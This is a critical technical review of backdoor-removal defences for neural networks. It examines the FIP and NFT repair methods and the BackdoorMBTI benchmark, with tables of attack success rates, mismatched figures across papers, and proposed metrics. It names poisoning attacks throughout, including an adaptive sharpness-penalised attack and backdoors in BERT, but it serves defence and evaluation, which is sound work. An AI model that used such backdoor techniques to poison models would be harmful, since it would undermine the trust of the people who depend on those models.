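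Part of this pattern probably comes from the choice of loss. The appendix defines it over the training images with their true labels, including those that carry the trigger. A backdoored network has learned to get those images wrong, so it isn't at a minimum of this loss. The Hessian calculations used batches of 200 images, of which about 20 would carry the trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%, and those 20 could account for much of the curvature. Any repair that corrects them would then reduce the sharpness. That would explain why ANP, which has no term for flatness, also removes almost all of it. Measuring the curvature on clean images alone would test the claim better.

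An adaptive attack in the same paper, in which the attacker trains the backdoored network with an extra penalty on sharpness, gives another reason for doubt. The strongest penalty lowered the ASR before repair from 100% to 76%, so flatness makes a backdoor harder to plant but does not rule one out. FIP still removed most of the backdoor's effect, but it left an ASR of 6.95%, compared with 1.86% when the attacker used no penalty.

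### The Fisher Information Matrix and the two penalties

Computing the Hessian at every training step is too expensive, so FIP uses the Fisher Information Matrix instead:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$ of input $x$. Each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative with respect to one weight, so it measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the network's confidence in correct labels.

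Suppose the derivatives on two clean images are 2 and 1 for one weight and 0.1 and 0.2 for another. The diagonal entries are (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 and (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. The first weight matters much more for clean images, so a repair should avoid moving it far.

FIP solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;L(\theta)+\eta_F\,\text{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data. The second penalises sharpness and is meant to remove the backdoor. The third protects clean accuracy. Here $\bar\theta$ denotes the weights before the repair, and $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix at those weights, which the defender calculates once from the clean data. In the example, the second weight can move ten times as far as the first for the same penalty. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties.

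The sharpness penalty relies on two claims: the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most its trace, and the trace of $F$ approximates the trace of the Hessian. The first claim holds at a true minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, but can fail elsewhere.

A faster version uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into directions and strengths, then trains only the strengths. For example, a convolutional layer with 819,200 weights has only 256 numbers to train. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average repair time from 91.7 to 20.8 seconds, plus 3.6 seconds for the decomposition. Karim and colleagues also tested the fast version with each penalty removed in turn. The table shows their results, averaged over eight attacks on CIFAR-10.

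| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Fast FIP without the sharpness penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| Fast FIP without the accuracy penalty | 1.4% | 86.9% |
| Complete fast FIP | 1.5% | 89.6% |

The accuracy penalty is clearly useful, since it saves 2.7 points of clean accuracy and barely raises the ASR. Fine-tuning without the sharpness penalty already lowers the ASR by 95 points, and adding the penalty lowers it by about another 3 points, so the theory about sharp minima explains only a small part of the repair.

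### Why the method can run on other tasks

FIP needs the network's weights, a differentiable loss and some clean labelled examples. Its formula has no terms specific to pixels, frames or points, and it doesn't search for a trigger or inspect batch-normalisation layers. Defenders can therefore apply it to a video or point-cloud classifier with few changes, as they can with plain fine-tuning. To use Neural Cleanse, they must first define what counts as a small trigger for each kind of input.

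The defence is harder to apply to object detectors because the Fisher matrix above assumes one correct label per input. A detector produces many candidate boxes per image, so a defender would first have to decide which probability to use for $p_\theta(y\mid x)$.

Karim and colleagues avoided this problem because their "object detection" experiment has no boxes. Their model uses ML-Decoder, a classification head that predicts which classes are present in a picture but not where they are, so the task is multi-label classification on object detection datasets. The mAP measures how well the model ranks pictures for each class, not box overlap. This experiment therefore doesn't test FIP on a detector such as Faster R-CNN or YOLOv5.

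The attack also differs from those in BadDet. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects in the same picture, such as a car, a person and a truck, and the attacker changes only the labels.

### What each task contributes

The table gives the scores before and after FIP. Image classification scores are averages over attacks, listed in the order of the datasets, and point-cloud scores are averages over the four attacks. Machine translation adds one more dataset.

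| Task | Datasets | Models | Attacks | Baselines | Clean data | Clean score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet | One residual network per dataset, and three other networks on CIFAR-10 | 14, 11, 9, 11 | 11 on the first two, 5 on the others | 1%, 3%, 5%, 3% of training set | 91.7 → 89.4%, 97.0 → 95.5%, 60.2 → 57.0%, 74.5 → 72.1% | 99.3 → 3.5%, 99.2 → 1.7%, 99.1 → 3.0%, 97.7 → 2.2% |
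| Multi-label classification | VOC 2007, VOC 2012, COCO | ML-Decoder | 1 | 6 | 5,000 images | mAP 92.5 → 89.4, 91.9 → 88.6, 88.0 → 85.2 | 86.4 → 16.1%, 84.8 → 13.8%, 85.6 → 15.0% |
| Video | UCF-101, HMDB-51 | ResNet-50 with an LSTM | 1 | 7 | 5% of each class | 75.6 → 72.4%, 45.0 → 40.6% | 81.3 → 12.1%, 80.2 → 9.0% |
| Point clouds | ModelNet | PointNet++ | 4 | 7 | 400 clouds | 89.7 → 86.2% | 88.3 → 12.3% |

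The four rows contain 54 combinations of dataset and attack, and 45 of these are in image classification. The full set of 14 attacks ran only on CIFAR-10. That total includes two attacks twice, once with a single target class and once with several. The other tasks use different attacks.

The evidence on transformers is more limited than the abstract suggests. FIP was tested on one, a small vision transformer called ViT-S, using CIFAR-10 and four attacks. It lowered the ASR to between 1.5% and 3.6% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 2 points. This is a good result, but there are no baselines to compare it with. The video model uses a convolutional network to extract features from each frame and passes them in order to an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, so it adds no evidence on transformers. The video test used the clean-label attack by Zhao and colleagues.

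The amount of clean data varies a lot between tasks. For video, it was 5% of each class, which is at most about seven clips. For the multi-label test, every defence received 5,000 clean images, but the training and validation sets of VOC 2007 together contain only 5,011. The source of the clean images is unclear, and few defenders would have so many.

Outside image classification, FIP's lead is small. It had the lowest ASR in six of the nine combinations, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. FT-SAM had a lower ASR on COCO and against two of the four point-cloud attacks. FIP kept the highest clean score in all four point-cloud tests and on all three multi-label datasets. Each result is a single value with no spread over repeated runs, so leads of a point or less mean little.

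### How the baselines were run

Karim and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, mostly from public code. For image classification, they list the settings and the amounts of clean data used, which favour some of the baselines. I-BAU received 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 1% for FIP, and also had more clean data on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

For the other tasks, they give the training schedule for FIP but not for the baselines. FIP trained for 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001 on video and for 20 passes at 0.001 on point clouds. A fair comparison requires equal tuning effort, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone retuned ANP or I-BAU for these inputs. On point clouds, for instance, I-BAU needs a limit on how far it may move each point, and a poorly chosen limit would make the defence look bad.

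Karim and colleagues think that I-BAU and AWM, a related method that masks weights, did poorly on video because a trigger is harder to approximate over several frames. That is plausible, but unsuitable settings could also have caused the poor results.

The more serious gap is that the video and point-cloud tests leave out plain fine-tuning. On the three multi-label datasets, fine-tuning left an ASR of 19.3%, 18.5% and 17.2%, only 2 to 5 points higher than FIP did. If the difference is as small for video and point clouds, FIP's two penalties add little there to ordinary training on clean data.

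### Neural mask Fine-Tuning and the repeated figures

The same group published a second repair method, Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024). They tested it on the same tasks, with the same multi-label experiment in place of object detection.

NFT multiplies each neuron's weights by a number $m$, called a mask, and trains only the masks. This resembles ANP, but $m$ has a lower limit above zero, so NFT weakens neurons without deleting them. The limit is lower in later layers, which can therefore change more. The clean data goes through MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 70% cat and 30% dog. The objective is

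$$\min_{M}\;L_{\text{mix}}(\theta\odot M)+\eta_c\,\lVert \mathbf{1}-M\rVert_1$$

where $M$ contains the masks, $L_{\text{mix}}$ is the loss on the blended images, and the last term keeps the masks close to 1. MixUp takes the place of a search for the trigger. For a simplified two-class network, Karim and colleagues argue that a low loss on blended images also guarantees a low loss on triggered images with correct labels, provided that the trigger is small enough.

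On CIFAR-10, NFT lowered the ASR by 95.6 points on average and clean accuracy by 1.8 points. FIP lowered them by 95.9 and 2.3 points, so the two methods are about equally good there. When Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, the ASR of the Blended attack after the repair was 99.6%, compared with 0.3% with MixUp.

Problems with the published figures complicate the comparison on other tasks. On point clouds, FIP and NFT have the same ASR and clean accuracy after the repair for all four attacks, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Some baseline figures also appear under different method names in the two papers. The FIP paper reports 13.6% ASR and 82.6% accuracy for I-BAU, while the NFT paper reports them for ANP. The point-cloud figures for FT-SAM and RNP are swapped between the papers. On UCF-101, RNP's result in the FIP paper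 is FT-SAM's in the NFT paper.

A few image results have similar problems. For ANP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, the FIP paper gives an ASR of 6.87% in one table and 2.84% in another, while the NFT paper gives 4.87%. The two papers also report identical results for FIP and NFT against three attacks on ImageNet.

The most likely explanation is that somebody miscopied or mislabelled figures while preparing two similar papers. The point-cloud results therefore can't count as separate evidence for each method, and the ranking of the baselines there is unreliable, but this doesn't show that either method fails. Both papers link to public code, so another group could repeat the tests.

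### BackdoorMBTI and what it adds

FIP is one method tested on several tasks, but a benchmark can run several methods through one pipeline. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that does this for images, text and audio, with 11 datasets, 17 attacks and 7 defences. It doesn't cover video, object detection or point clouds, and it doesn't include FIP or NFT.

The published experiments cover less than the toolkit does. They use three datasets, one for each kind of data, and test one model and four attacks on each. Yu and colleagues repeat the tests with noisy inputs and with 25% of the labels changed at random. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning without that noise.

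| Data, model and attack | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-18, BadNets | 94.9 → 3.5% | 77.1 → 78.4% |
| Audio, small convolutional network, Blended | 95.6 → 0.3% | 89.6 → 91.0% |
| Audio, small convolutional network, DABA | 91.9 → 31.4% | 88.6 → 90.7% |
| Text, BERT, BadNets | 99.8 → 17.8% | 85.8 → 79.6% |

Fine-tuning was the only repair that worked fairly consistently on all three kinds of data, perhaps because it makes the fewest assumptions about the model. Pruning failed on BERT, a text transformer. Yu and colleagues explain that their two pruning methods work on batch-normalisation layers, which BERT lacks. Neural Cleanse ran only on images because its implementation restricts input size. *Defenses*, in BackdoorMBTI's documentation, now lists nine methods, three of which, including Neural Cleanse, support only images.

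The image results need some caution because the undefended ResNet-18 seems badly undertrained. It reached only about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 94% for a similar network in BackdoorBench. Fine-tuning could therefore raise its accuracy simply by continuing the training.

Activation clustering, which Yu and colleagues also describe as promising, appears to have done no better than chance against BadNets on images. It flagged 45% of the poisoned examples and, judging by its overall accuracy of 54%, about the same share of the clean ones. They also report that wrong labels raised the average accuracy of the detection methods from 62.8% to 68.2%. With a poisoning rate of 10%, however, a detector that flags nothing scores about 90%, so this increase is weak evidence of how well the detectors find poison.

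### The search for an independent re-test

There seems to be no independent re-test of FIP from 2025 or 2026. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) uses FIP as a standard example in a theory of data poisoning and predicts when it should work well. The paper endorses the idea but adds no new measurement. It also describes poisoning as preparing a "wide basin", which fits poorly with Karim and colleagues' claim that poisoning leads to a sharp minimum.

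Work on related repairs suggests that a re-test of FIP should start by checking whether backdoors return. Min and colleagues tested ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM, three of FIP's main baselines, and found that backdoors tend to return when a repair leaves the weights close to those of the backdoored model. FIP may be especially prone to this because its accuracy penalty is designed to keep many weights close to those values, and its fast version can change only the singular values. A flatter minimum might protect it, but nobody appears to have checked.

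It is also unclear how much FIP depends on the source of the clean data. For CIFAR-10 and video, Karim and colleagues set clean examples aside from the original training data. Wei and colleagues showed that other repair methods can reduce accuracy much more when the clean images come from elsewhere. FIP also uses the clean data to decide which weights to protect, so images from another source could make it protect the wrong ones.

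### Why one average is misleading

FIP's average ASR after the repair depends on how the results are weighted. It is 4.3% across all 54 combinations of dataset and attack in the table, but 10.1% if the results are averaged within each of the four tasks first and then across tasks. Neither weighting is obviously right, because the first figure mostly describes image classification and the second gives two video tests as much weight as 45 image tests.

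The same ASR also means different things on different tasks. A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes puts 10% of triggered inputs in the target class. On UCF-101, which has 101 classes, guessing gives an ASR of about 1%, so an ASR of 10% is about ten times the guessing rate.

Guessing is only a rough reference, because a working classifier makes far fewer mistakes. A clean model's ordinary errors produce an ASR of only about 1% with ten classes, but with two classes every error on a triggered input lands in the target class. In BackdoorMBTI's text test, the fine-tuned BERT misclassified 20.4% of clean sentences and had an ASR of 17.8%. Ordinary errors could account for all of that ASR, so the backdoor may be gone.

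If a repair ruins a two-class model, the ASR can become almost meaningless. After pruning, BERT had an accuracy of about 50% and usually an ASR of exactly 0% or 100%, presumably because it gave every input the same label, as NAD's ruined networks did on ImageNet-1K. Averaging such values with the ASR of a 101-class video model would mix two unrelated effects.

Clean scores have a similar problem, because a two-point drop in mAP is not equivalent to a two-point drop in accuracy. Suppose a model labels three pictures "dog" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first two contain a dog. Average precision for dogs is 1. If a repair swaps the last two confidences, average precision falls to (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model still labels the same three pictures "dog", so accuracy does not change. The same drop in accuracy can also matter more when the starting accuracy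 is lower. On HMDB-51, FIP lost 4.4 points from a starting accuracy of 45.0%, which is about a tenth of the correct answers.

### Comparing each task with its own clean model

A better report would compare each repaired model with a clean model for the same task. The tester would train the same network on the same data without poison, then give it the same triggered inputs. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the ASR before and after the repair, and $S_c$ the share of triggered inputs on which the clean model happens to do what the attacker wanted. The share of the backdoor's effect that remains is

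$$R=\frac{S_1-S_c}{S_0-S_c}$$

$K=A_1/A_c$ is the repaired model's clean score, $A_1$, as a fraction of the clean model's score, $A_c$.

The video result shows why $S_c$ matters. FIP reduced the ASR on UCF-101 from 81.3% to 12.1%. If a clean model put 0.2% of triggered clips in the target class, 14.7% of the backdoor's effect would remain. But Zhao and colleagues designed this trigger to push even a clean network towards the target class. If a clean model put 10% of triggered clips there, only 2.9% of the effect would remain, and the repair would be about as good as it is on images.

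Karim and colleagues report clean models only for image classification. They list these models' ASR as exactly 0 on all four datasets, with and without each defence. Models that make ordinary errors are unlikely to all score exactly 0, so these entries are probably placeholders. They report no clean models for the other tasks, so neither $R$ nor $K$ can be calculated for those tasks.

For images, the clean accuracy is still informative. On CIFAR-10, the models repaired with FIP score 2.3 points below the backdoored models, but on average 5.8 points below the clean model, which scores 95.2%, and $K$ is 94%. When Karim and colleagues ran FIP on the clean model, it lost only 1.1 points, so most of the 5.8-point gap seems to come from the attacks rather than the repair.

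Testers should report $R$ and $K$ for each task rather than average them across tasks, because the clean score behind $K$ is mAP for one task and accuracy for another. $R$ also becomes unstable when the original attack was weak. To summarise the results, testers could set limits for each task in advance, such as at most 5% of the backdoor's effect remaining and at least 95% of the clean score kept, and count the tasks on which a defence meets both.
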